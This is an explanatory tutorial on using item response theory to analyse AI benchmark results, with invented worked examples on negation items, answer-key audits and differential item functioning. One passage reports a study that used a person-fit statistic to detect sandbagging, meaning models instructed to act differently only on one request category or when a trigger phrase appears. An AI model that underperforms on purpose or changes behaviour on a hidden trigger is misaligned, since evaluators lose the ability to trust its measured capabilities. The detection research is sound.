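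The evaluator next tests the fit by hiding some entries of the matrix, fitting the rest, and comparing the predictions with the hidden answers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, does this five times, hiding a random 20% of the entries each time. The usual score is log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual result). A log loss of 0.69 is no better than tossing a coin, and 0.35 means the fit typically gave the actual result a probability of about 70%.

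This check can detect only patterns that also appear in other entries. To find a peculiarity confined to one model and one item, the evaluator has to hold out some of that model's repeated runs on that item instead.

The last step is to compare each answer with its fitted success probability, P. The standardized residual is

(answer − P) / √(P(1 − P))

where the answer is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Failing an item with P = 0.95 gives a residual of −4.4, while failing one with P = 0.10 gives only −0.3. The second failure says almost nothing about the model, though both look the same in a list of wrong answers.

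### The expected score on the negation items

Suppose the evaluator estimates item difficulties by fitting a 2PL to the other models' answers, then estimates the invented model's ability from its 960 ordinary items, leaving out the negation items. Including the model's failures on the negation items would lower its estimated ability and raise those items' estimated difficulty, which would hide part of the weakness under investigation.

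The invented results for the 40 negation items are:

| Fitted success probability | Items | Expected right answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 8.0 | 1.60 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Total | 40 | 30.8 | 4.57 |

Each item contributes P to the expected score and P(1 − P) to the variance. The expected score is therefore 30.8 out of 40, or 77%, with a standard deviation of √4.57 = 2.14. The model got 26, so

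z = (26 − 30.8) / 2.14 = −2.24

About 8.8 points of the original 20.8-point gap arose because the negation items are harder for models in general. The other 12 points are attributable to the invented model.

The evidence is also weaker than it first seemed. A z of −2.24 or lower has a probability of about 1.3% on a bell curve, which only approximates the distribution of a whole-number score on 40 items. Adding up the exact probabilities of every score from 0 to 26 gives 2.5%, before any correction for how many other properties the evaluator looked at.

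The ten reruns provide a fairer test. They averaged 27.2 right answers, 3.6 below the expected score. Averaging ten runs reduces the variance from run noise from about 2.50 to 0.25 but leaves the other 2.07 unchanged, so the standard deviation is 1.52 and z is −2.36. The reruns therefore give much the same evidence as the first run.

### Items and models that do not fit

Residuals can also show whether the trouble lies with an item rather than with one model. Rasch analysts use two summaries of an item's residuals, outfit and infit:

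outfit = average over models of (answer − P)² / (P(1 − P))

infit = sum over models of (answer − P)² / sum over models of P(1 − P)

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. A few very surprising answers can raise outfit a lot. In a matrix of 50 models, a single failure where the predicted probability of success was 0.95 adds 0.38 to the item's outfit. Infit gives more weight to models whose ability is close to the item's difficulty, so it is better at detecting unexpected patterns in those models' answers.

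Stanford AIMS Lab says that, by convention, values above 1.3 suggest noise or a second ability, values above 2 are serious, and values below 0.7 suggest redundant items. If some weak models have memorized an item, their unexpected successes raise its outfit. If only the invented model struggles with negation, the 40 items should fit the other models well. High values on many of these items would suggest that several models struggle with negation or that the items are faulty.

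The conventional limits can work poorly on short tests. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) applies a Rasch-type model to a seven-item questionnaire about computer skills. Respondent infit was below the 0.7 limit for 38% of the humans and 43% of the simulated respondents, which is too many for the limit to be much use in finding unusual ones.

Simulation shows how large a value chance alone would produce in a particular data set. The same paper measures how strongly the human residuals follow a shared pattern and gets values of about 1.6 on two questionnaires. For each questionnaire, it then generates 100 artificial data sets from the fitted model, which has no such pattern. The simulated values averaged 1.21 and never reached 1.5, so the observed pattern was very unlikely to be due to chance.

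Person-fit statistics apply the same idea to one language model's answers. One of them, l_z, takes the log-probability of the model's whole pattern of answers, subtracts the value expected for a model of its ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones gets a low l_z even if its total score is ordinary.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, which is deliberately behaving differently on a test. They instructed models to be extremely cautious, either only on one category of harmful request or only when a trigger phrase appeared. l_z detected at least 80% of these cases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

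A model that was extra cautious on every item could give answers resembling those of a model that is simply more cautious, so the researchers also compared its ability with an earlier estimate. l_z is also less sensitive to a suspected weakness on 40 items out of 1,000, because the other 960 answers dilute the effect. Comparing expected and observed scores on those 40 items is more sensitive, but the evaluator must already suspect that negation is the problem.

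### Mapping which models fail which items

The latent space item response model (LSIRM) can reveal kinds of items that nobody has thought of. It places every language model and every item as a point on a map, and a greater distance between them means a lower chance of success:

log-odds(correct) = ability − difficulty − distance between model and item

Under the 1PL or 2PL, a language model with higher ability is more likely to answer every item correctly. With the distance term, a weaker model can be more likely than a stronger one to correctly answer the items close to it. Items end up near each other if the same models do unexpectedly well on them.

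In November 2026, Luo and colleagues used this method to map 1,348 language models and the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard. The total scores of two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order and Smaug did better on logical deductions about three objects.

A more extreme contrast appeared on Web of Lies, a task whose items fell into two groups according to whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". The model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Both models' failures were perfectly predictable from the answer key, even though their overall scores of 49% and 51% look like guessing.

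Such patterns help predict answers left out of the fit. In a separate analysis of 100 models, Luo and colleagues started with a version that already accounted for each model's tendency to do well or badly on items with particular correct answers. Adding the map reduced log loss on the left-out answers from 0.354 to 0.332, with a reduction in all ten tests. This small but real improvement raised the typical probability given to the actual result from 70% to 72%.

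The score that remains after removing an unwanted pattern may not measure true ability. Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score was due to the correct-answer pattern, then ranked the models again without it. Of two models that differed by 14 right answers, one moved from 396th to 814th and the other from 344th to 97th.

It is doubtful that the new ranks are better, so the map is more useful for suggesting where to look than for correcting scores. In a smaller experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment moved the ranking further from the one produced by scoring the full text of the options, with the correlation between the two falling from 0.98 to 0.88.

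The evaluator investigating negation could mark the 40 items on such a map. If they cluster far from the invented model, models may really differ in how well they handle negation. If they are scattered among the other items, "questions with a negation" is less likely to be the right description of the weakness. Even if the items cluster, the reason could be something else they share, such as "No" as the correct answer.

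### How much the fit can be trusted

IRT was developed for human tests, where thousands of people answer perhaps 50 questions. Benchmarks have thousands of items but often only tens or hundreds of models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (July 2026) tested how this difference affects the results. They used three versions of IRT to generate artificial response matrices from the item parameters and ability distributions of six widely used benchmarks. Because they knew the true values, they could measure how well each estimation method recovered them across 18,000 simulated conditions.

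Jiang and colleagues compared four methods for estimating the parameters: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), variational inference, and a trained neural network. MCMC draws many plausible sets of parameters and is slow. Variational inference replaces that sampling with a faster approximation. Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while methods that scaled could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

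This qualifies an earlier, more optimistic result. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reports that variational inference was as accurate as MCMC and orders of magnitude faster. That may not hold for a few dozen language models that cluster into a strong group and a weak one.

Odd distributions of ability also occur outside AI. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted 504 data sets from 273 studies twice, once assuming a bell curve and once estimating the distribution's shape from the responses. In more than half of the data sets, the two distributions differed by at least 10 percentage points somewhere on the scale. Reliability usually changed little if the item estimates stayed fixed, but refitting everything sometimes had larger effects. A high reliability coefficient therefore does not guarantee that an expected score such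 as 30.8 is right. Fitting the matrix both ways and comparing the expected scores is a more direct check.

Adding models also helps, though slowly. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, errors in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving the errors took four times as many models. Rerunning the same models reduces run noise but doesn't add models.

The number of models needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In the negation example, random errors in the difficulty estimates matter little. The standard error of a 1PL difficulty is about 1 / √(sum of P(1 − P) over the models). If P(1 − P) averages 0.15, 25 unrelated models give a standard error of about 0.5 per item. These errors partly cancel over 40 items and add an uncertainty of about 0.45 to the expected score, which changes z from −2.24 to −2.20.

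An error that affects all 40 items in the same direction is much more serious. If the negation items were 0.5 harder on the log-odds scale than the fit indicates, the expected score would be 28.3 instead of 30.8. The invented model's z would be only −1.0, leaving little to explain.

An evaluator can test for instability by copying the approach of Jiang and colleagues on a small scale. The evaluator generates artificial answers from the fitted parameters, with the same number of models and spread of abilities, then refits the parameters to those answers and checks how much the expected score changes. If it often changes by 2 or 3, the shortfall of 4.8 is not convincing. The simulation assumes that the chosen version of IRT is correct, so it cannot reveal errors in that assumption.

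### Related models counted as independent

A matrix with hundreds of rows may contain far fewer independent models, because developers release the same model in several versions and other people fine-tune and republish it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Such agreement was generally higher between models that shared a developer or architecture or were similar in size.

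Suppose a matrix has 100 models in ten families of ten, and the residuals of models in the same family have a correlation of 0.3. Those 100 models provide about as much information about an item's difficulty as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27 unrelated models. Software that treats every row as independent will report standard errors about half as large as they should be.

Related models can also push the difficulties of all 40 negation items in the same direction. If most models in the matrix descend from one base model that handles negation well, the items will look easy and other models will seem to have a special weakness. Relatives of the invented model may share its weakness, which would make the items look harder and hide the problem.

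One remedy is to keep a single model from each family, but that may leave too few models to fit the item response model. It is often better to leave out one whole family at a time, starting with the relatives of the model under investigation, then refit and see whether the expected score changes much. One can also compute standard errors by resampling whole families instead of individual models.

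These remedies address only relationships the evaluator can identify. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also finds that more accurate models agree more on their errors, so models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this overlap by having each model answer every item five times. For each pair of models, it considers all pairings of their answers in which at least one is wrong, and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. Using several runs makes it less likely that one coincidence will look like a shared weakness.

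### Several abilities forced into one

The usual versions of IRT give each language model one ability for the whole test. If the test requires several abilities, a model that is weak in one will have patterned residuals, and the evaluator may attribute them to the wrong cause. Suppose that 30 of the 40 negation items are logic puzzles and the invented model is bad at logic. Its score on those 40 items would fall below the expected 30.8 even if it read every "not" correctly.

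Researchers disagree about how serious this is for language models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may be enough, because current models all start by learning to predict Internet text, which may dominate their performance. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) partly supports this, since most of the benchmarks it uses for models in pre-training rank them by strongly related abilities.

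*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) argues that an analysis assuming one ability cannot detect whether it has merged several. Separate abilities will also look like one if models improve at everything together. For safety benchmarks, at least, one ability is clearly too few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor fitted poorly and explained only 47% of the variation in models' abilities across eight benchmarks. Three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

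How well a single ability explains the results may also differ within a benchmark. Takayama and Shimizu found that one main pattern was more dominant in MMLU's high school psychology items than in its abstract algebra items. An analysis can also find only one ability because its statistical tests are too weak to detect more. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), which analyzes a benchmark of difficult academic questions, therefore simulates models whose abilities in different subjects range from identical to unrelated, to show how different the abilities would have to be for its tests to detect the difference.

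Multidimensional IRT gives each language model several abilities and lets items depend on them to different degrees. In an exploratory analysis, the software finds the abilities and the evaluator interprets them afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the evaluator specifies beforehand which items belong to which ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* favors confirmatory analysis because the data can then reject the proposed structure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compares versions of the IRT model by how well they predict held-out answers, which guards against adding abilities that fit only noise.

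For the negation example, the evaluator could fit separate abilities for logic, factual knowledge and other subjects, then recalculate the expected score. If the shortfall disappears, it was probably due to a weakness in a subject. Adding too many abilities could hide the failure, though, because one of them might amount to "handling negation". The invented model would score low on that ability, and its residuals would look normal even though it still had the weakness.

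Items can also depend on each other for reasons too narrow to count as an ability. IRT assumes local independence, meaning that once ability and the item parameters are known, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Grouped items break this assumption, and correlations between the residuals of pairs of items may reveal the dependence. In the earlier case of ten questions in four languages, the standard deviation of 2.14 would double and z would shrink from −2.24 to −1.12.

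### Probabilities hidden behind yes or no

Scoring a single answer as right or wrong also hides how close the language model was to the other outcome. At temperature zero, a model scores 1 whether it gives the correct option a probability of 51% or 99%.

Takayama and Shimizu's method, which they published in November 2026, can use the probabilities directly. In ordinary IRT, each answer y is 0 or 1, and the fit minimizes the sum of

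−y ln(P) − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

Fractional-response IRT keeps this formula but lets y be any number from 0 to 1. The estimates remain sound if the average value of y at each ability equals P, even though the formula no longer describes the exact distribution of y. Models with only final answers available can stay in the same matrix with scores of 0 or 1.

In the simulations, a model's probabilities improved the item estimates considerably more than its yes/no answers did. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with yes/no answers reduced item errors slightly more than adding another 100 with yes/no answers. But adding a few models with yes/no answers to 100 models with probabilities made the item estimates worse, because the method gave noisy and precise observations equal weight.

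The simulations behind these results assume that both formats measure the same success probability, which may not be true of real data. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from one leaderboard with yes/no scores from another. For the 22 models that appeared in both, the yes/no scores tended to produce higher ability estimates. Much of the difference disappeared when the researchers scored each model's most probable option as its answer, though differences in prompts and software may also have contributed. An evaluator who mixed the two formats carelessly could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in ability.

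Fractional responses are also unavailable for many current systems. Some companies do not release the probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single probability for the correct option at the start. Even if it had one, it might differ from the chance that the model's reasoning ends in the right answer.

Repeated runs are the more general solution, because the share of correct answers estimates the success probability directly and includes the effect of any reasoning. This gives AI evaluators an advantage over psychologists, who can't ask a person the same question ten times without them remembering it. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, with enough runs, evaluators can check directly whether a single ability and a single difficulty account for the success probabilities.

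A simple version of that check is to compare the invented model with another that does equally well on ordinary items. If the other model has clearly higher success probabilities on the negation items, and the invented model has clearly higher ones on some other kind of item, no single ranking of ability can account for both results, so the 1PL and 2PL would fail even if they were fitted carefully. The reversal would be evidence of an interaction between model and item, though a faulty answer key could still be the cause.

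## Finding faulty items and wrong answer keys

Repeated runs can't reveal a wrong answer key, because a model that answers correctly loses the point every time. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that wrong keys and similar faults are common on hard benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they had physics PhD students find out why GPT-5.6-Sol, then one of the leading models, had failed a set of physics questions. The set included 154 questions from two of the benchmarks, all of which the model had failed in five out of five attempts. The question or reference answer was defective in 99 of these cases, the scorer had rejected a correct answer in 44, and the failure was the model's own error in only 11.

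These faults produce different patterns in the response matrix. With a wrong key, stronger models lose the point more often than weaker ones, because they are more likely to answer correctly. An ambiguous question can split the models, with each one following the same reading on every run. A broken scorer lowers the scores of only those models that write their answers in a form it doesn't accept. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the scorer accepted 7 dollars but not 7.00 dollars.

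Scoring faults are most misleading when an evaluator is studying a single model. If a key is wrong, nearly every good model fails the item, so item response theory rates it as very hard and predicts a low chance of success for every model. But if the scorer rejects "7.00" and only one model writes the answer that way, the item looks easy and that model seems to have a special weakness. Comparisons with other models won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to read the model's answers. Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K items and found about 30 invalid ones, 93% of which were due to scoring problems.

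### Deciding which items to read

Experts can rarely read thousands of items, so an audit should start where faults are most common. Items that every model fails are a good place to start, but they are easy to overlook because evaluators usually drop them before fitting an item response model. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found 27 items among 20,986 that all their general-purpose language models failed. They read all 27 and judged 22 to be mislabeled and the other 5 to have no clear best answer. On a benchmark that current models still find difficult, more of these items will be too hard rather than faulty.

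Next come the items that strong models fail more often than weak ones. Under the one-parameter model, a higher ability raises the chance of success on every item, and local independence means that the answers to two items are related only through ability. Across models, therefore,

covariance of the two answers = covariance of their success probabilities

The probabilities of answering two items correctly both rise with ability, so their covariance can't be negative. An item that tends to correlate negatively with the rest of the test breaks this rule and is worth checking for a flaw or a wrong answer key.

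Truong and colleagues ranked the items in nine benchmarks by a correlation of this kind and had reviewers read the 50 most suspicious items in each. Up to 84% of the items reviewed in a benchmark had a real fault. In GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty items that an earlier careful revision had missed. One item in a safety benchmark used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about the animal instead scored better.

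Items can also correlate negatively when all the keys are right, if the test requires more than one ability. If enough models behaved like the two that had opposite results on the Web of Lies task, "Yes" items would correlate negatively with "No" items even though none was faulty. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because the method found more faults with more models and greater variety among them.

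### Comparing a rising curve with a falling one

Land and Bikel developed a more precise test for a wrong key. They collected answers from 114 models on three ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks and four preference benchmarks, where the model picks the best of two or more replies to a user. Their test uses d, the upper limit in the four-parameter model, which is the probability that an extremely strong language model matches the key. If d = 1, the curve rises with ability from the lower limit c to 1. If d = 0, it falls from c to 0, which is expected when the key is wrong, because weak models sometimes match the wrong key by accident and very strong ones never do.

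Wrong keys could distort the ability estimates, so Land and Bikel fitted the model in two stages. They first estimated abilities from 16,300 items on which the models' results were reasonably consistent with their results on the rest of the same subset. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted each of 19,164 items separately, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. An item's score is

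average log-likelihood with d = 0 − average log-likelihood with d = 1

where the log-likelihood of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better.

Suppose ten weak models answer an item and five get it right, while ten strong models all get it wrong. A rising curve fits these results best when it is flat at 25%, which gives an average log-likelihood of 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56. A falling curve can give the weak models 50% and the strong ones almost 0%, for an average of 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.35. The item's score is the difference, about 0.2, which is strong evidence that something is wrong with the item.

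Letting the software choose d freely works less well because it can settle on a solution that is not the best. It gave one mislabeled item d = 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, even though the falling curve fitted that item better than the rising one.

The score was positive for 874 items. About 81% of these were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items that the method did not flag. Leaving aside items with no clear best answer, 95% of the top 200 were mislabeled. Simpler rankings did worse, though some came close:

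| Way of ranking the items | Mislabeled among the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Falling curve compared with rising curve | 95.0% |
| How often the ten strongest models miss the item | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on the four item parameters | 90.0% |
| Low fitted ceiling d | 87.0% |
| How often all models miss the item | 73.5% |
| Low discrimination in a two-parameter fit | 72.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving more weight to the strongest models. An evaluator could do almost as well without fitting any curves by sorting the items by how often the ten best models miss them. The method also works with fewer models. With half the models, the share of the top 100 items that were mislabeled fell only from 98% to 97%. It fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

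### How wrong labels get into benchmarks

Many of the errors Land and Bikel found came from the rules developers used to build the benchmarks. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a good reply with a flawed one. Its hard version shortens the good reply and lengthens the flawed one to test whether models prefer style to substance. Some of the good replies ended up too short to do what the user asked. When a user asked how to make escargot, the supposedly better reply was a one-sentence summary, while the supposedly worse one was a full recipe. The method flagged 32% of the chat items in this version.

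Other errors came from older benchmarks. In one GSM8K question, two people each eat 4 apples a day for 30 days, which makes 240 apples, but the answer key lists 150. A later multiple-choice version kept the wrong key and left 240 out of the options. Some items had no single right answer. For example, one question had two options that differed only by a space.

Wrong keys can also make a model look better than it is. Land and Bikel tested six reward models, which developers use to score replies during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong labels on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the others. It may have been trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Its training data is not public, so Land and Bikel could not tell which.

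### Wrong key or shared weakness

All of these statistical methods treat disagreement between strong models and the key as evidence against the key. But strong models learn from similar text and tend to make similar mistakes, so they may all be wrong about the same item. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, give an example in which someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models they tested failed to identify "it" as the coffee, so a method that relied on those models would have flagged a good item.

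The 95% precision that Land and Bikel report does not fully answer this objection, because another model, GPT-5.4, supplied most of the labels they treated as correct. It read arguments from strong models for and against each key, then gave a verdict. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models in the study. Removing it hardly changed the ranking, but it could still share a misconception with the remaining models. Land and Bikel read the highest-scoring items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a key when no answer was clearly best.

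They could not judge the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, so they assumed that all of its keys were right. Six of its 165 items still had positive scores. Weak models seemed to answer these almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same wrong option. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be tempting, so this may well be a shared weakness. Some of the six keys could also be wrong, although GPQA Diamond includes only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly. The response matrix would look the same in either case, so statistics can flag an item for review but can't prove that its key is wrong.

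Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the question or its key is wrong, preferably after working on the question before looking at the key. Ansari and colleagues asked for this on two of their six benchmarks. Experts can still disagree. On the other four benchmarks, two reviewers examined each of 196 failed questions and disagreed on 56, including 19 where one blamed the question or its key and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each disagreement. The reviewers also saw an AI's preliminary review, which may have made them agree more often.

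Careful review can also miss many errors. Epoch AI, a research organization, had expert mathematicians check every problem in its FrontierMath benchmark. When it reviewed a random sample a second time, it found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update that followed in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. An AI review of each question can therefore find faults that people missed, though people should still confirm them.

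### Failures that remain after cleaning

A model's last few errors on an old benchmark can include real mistakes, not only bad labels. Some developers had stopped reporting results on GSM8K, where leading models already scored about 95%, roughly because they assumed the remaining errors were bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption on samples from fifteen older benchmarks. For nearly all the benchmarks, they gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answer keys, removed badly written questions, and called the results platinum benchmarks.

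The effect of cleaning varied greatly between benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K it fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the errors were genuine. On Winograd WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. An evaluator can't assume that bad labels cause the same share of errors on every benchmark.

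Cleaning also made real patterns of failure easier to see. When asked which of two events happened second, some models named the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and three models failed more than 85% of them. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number. In one problem about school buses, it correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737 but then answered 738, with the explanation that there can't be a fraction of a bus. On new problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

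Those models date from 2024 and January 2025. Newer models do well on much harder questions once experts have repaired or removed the faulty ones. Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on 50 questions in condensed matter theory rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after experts repaired 29 of them and removed one. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, its published score was 32.3%, but it scored 87.5% on the 54 problems kept after the audit. It had already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited problems before any repairs, so most of the difference came from the grading or the choice of problems.

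The results on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, call for more caution. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on them rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Reviewers checked the 98 questions that the model had failed in an earlier run but none of the 104 it had passed, and the researchers removed 86 of the failed questions. If the model scored nothing on those 86, removing them would raise its score to about 82%, which is enough to account for the whole increase. Removing faulty questions is legitimate, but a wrong key can also give a model credit for a wrong answer, and an audit of failures alone misses those cases. The results on condensed matter theory and CritPt are more convincing because experts reviewed the questions regardless of how the model had answered.

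Even on the cleaned sets, GPT-5.6-Sol missed 45 questions in at least three of four attempts. Sometimes it worked out everything it needed and then answered a slightly different question. For one question, it found the three correct numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when it should have added the numbers. Other times, its conclusion failed in a special case that the question allowed. Ansari and colleagues noticed these patterns while reading the failures but did not test them on new questions, so the patterns are less certain than the two that Vendrow and colleagues confirmed.

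### The negation items after the audit

In the invented example, the evaluator reads all 40 negation items and the model's answers, starting with the 8 items that the model failed in every rerun. Three of the 8 have wrong keys because the person who wrote each key overlooked the "not". One key, for example, gives iron as the metal that does not rust. Most other models failed these three items too, which is why the items' fitted success probability was only 0.10. The evaluator removes the three items and finds no fault in the other 37.

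| | All 40 items | 37 sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the first run | 26 (65.0%) | 26 (70.3%) |
| Gap from ordinary items | 20.8 points | 15.6 points |
| z for that gap | −2.73 | −2.05 |
| Expected right answers | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| Shortfall from expected | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| z for the shortfall | −2.24 | −2.17 |

The raw gap shrinks by a quarter, but the shortfall from the expected score barely changes. The three bad items were already rated as very hard under item response theory, so they contributed only 0.3 to the expected score. The exact probability of a score of 26 or lower rises from 2.5% to 3.1%. The ten reruns, which averaged 27.2 right answers, give a z of −2.31 instead of −2.36.

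Three scoring errors would have mattered much more. If the scorer had rejected three of this model's correct answers on items that other models passed, correcting them would have raised its score to 29 out of 40. The expected score is 30.8, so z would be only −0.84, leaving little to explain.

The evaluator should also read a random sample of the ordinary items, because cleaning only the negation items makes the comparison unfair. If 3% of the 960 ordinary items also had wrong keys and the model failed them all, removing them would raise its accuracy on ordinary items from 85.8% to 88.5% and widen the raw gap again, to 18.2 points.

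The three bad items also provide a clue about why the model fails other negation items. A model that overlooked "not" would have chosen iron, matched the wrong key and received the point. The invented model gave the correct answer to all three items in every rerun, so it does not always overlook the word.

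## Testing whether items work differently for different groups of models

After the audit, the invented model still gets only 26 of the 37 sound negation items right, though its ability and the items' difficulty predict 30.5. The next step is to check whether other models in its family also do worse than predicted on negation. If the whole family does worse on these items than equally able models from elsewhere, the cause is probably something the family shares, such as its training data. Psychologists say an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Testing organizations routinely check for DIF, mainly to find questions that may be unfair to women, ethnic minorities or people with disabilities.

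### Comparing models of equal ability

Two groups of models can score differently on an item without differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose strong models get an item right 90% of the time and weak models 50%, whatever their family. If 90% of the models in one family are strong and only 10% in another, the two families will score 86% and 54% on the item. The whole 32-point gap comes from the difference in ability, since the item works the same way for both families.

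In the HarmBench data behind *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, 48 closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, passed 78% of the items on average, while 33 open-weight models passed 51%. The paper's DIF tests compare the groups only after matching them on fitted ability, so this gap alone does not count as DIF.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is uniform if an item puts one group at the same disadvantage at every level of ability, measured in the log-odds of a correct answer. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of mathematics questions written in LaTeX, which some companies' models may read more easily than other models of equal mathematical ability because of their training data.

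DIF is non-uniform if its size or direction changes with ability. Memorization tends to cause this. If half the models in a family have memorized an item, the success rate might rise from 20% to 60% among the family's weak models (a change of 1.8 in log-odds) but only from 90% to 95% among its strong ones (a change of 0.7).

### A worked Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts models into bands of similar ability, called strata, compares the groups' results on an item within each stratum, and combines these comparisons. The focal group is the one for which the item may work differently, and the reference group is the one it is compared with.

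In this invented example, 160 models answer one of the sound negation items. The focal group is 80 models from the invented model's family, and the reference group is 80 models from other families.

| Ability stratum | Group | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reference | 20 | 20 |
| Low | Focal | 12 | 28 |
| High | Reference | 36 | 4 |
| High | Focal | 30 | 10 |

The odds of success are the number right divided by the number wrong. In the low stratum they are 1 for the reference group and 0.43 for the focal group, a ratio of 2.33. In the high stratum they are 9 and 3, a ratio of 3. The test combines the strata like this:

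odds ratio = sum of (reference right × focal wrong / stratum total) ÷ sum of (reference wrong × focal right / stratum total)

= (20 × 28 / 80 + 36 × 10 / 80) ÷ (20 × 12 / 80 + 4 × 30 / 80) = 11.5 / 4.5 = 2.56

A reference model therefore has about 2.6 times the odds of success of an equally able focal model. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organization, converts this ratio to a scale called delta:

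delta = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio) = −2.20

A negative delta means that the item is harder for the focal group.

To test for chance, the evaluator works out how many right answers the reference group would get if the item worked the same way for both groups. Each group makes up half of each stratum, so the reference group should get half of the right answers, which is 16 of the 32 in the low stratum and 33 of the 66 in the high one. That makes 49, but the reference group actually got 56. The variance of this count in a stratum is

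reference models × focal models × total right × total wrong / (stratum total² × (stratum total − 1))

which comes to 4.86 and 2.92, or 7.78 altogether. Subtracting 0.5 to correct for using whole-number counts gives

chi-square = (|56 − 49| − 0.5)² / 7.78 = 5.43

This is above 3.84, the usual 5% threshold. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

### Reading size and significance together

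ETS sorts DIF into three classes by the size of delta and its statistical significance (Maeda and Lu, 2025, *Finding Words Associated with DIF*). DIF is negligible if delta's absolute value is less than 1 or delta is not significantly different from zero. It is large if delta's absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. Otherwise, it is intermediate.

The example's delta of −2.20 has a standard error of about 0.89. Its magnitude is only (2.20 − 1) / 0.89 = 1.35 standard errors above 1, which is not significant, so the item belongs in the intermediate class, although it would count as large based on size alone.

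With half as many models in the same proportions, the odds ratio would still be 2.56, but chi-square would be 2.28 and the result would no longer be significant. With 16,000 models, an odds ratio of 1.1 would be significant even though it changes the success probability by at most a little over 2 percentage points. The p-value mostly reflects the number of models, and the odds ratio alone doesn't show how much it could have varied by chance.

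Response matrices for language models are usually small by the standards of educational testing. Maeda and Lu say that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of examinees in each group, if not thousands. In the HarmBench audit, the only named developers with enough models for a stable comparison were OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11. With so few models, an odds ratio would have to be above about 5 to reach significance, even on an item as informative as the one in the example.

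The evidence is weaker still if the models are related. With the clustering assumed earlier (families of ten, residual correlation 0.3), the 160 models would provide only about as much evidence as 43 unrelated ones, and an odds ratio of 2.56 could easily be due to chance. Testing many items also adds false alarms. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing organization ACT, warns that when a test flags only about 5% of items, a sizeable share of those flags may be due to chance.

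### Using logistic regression

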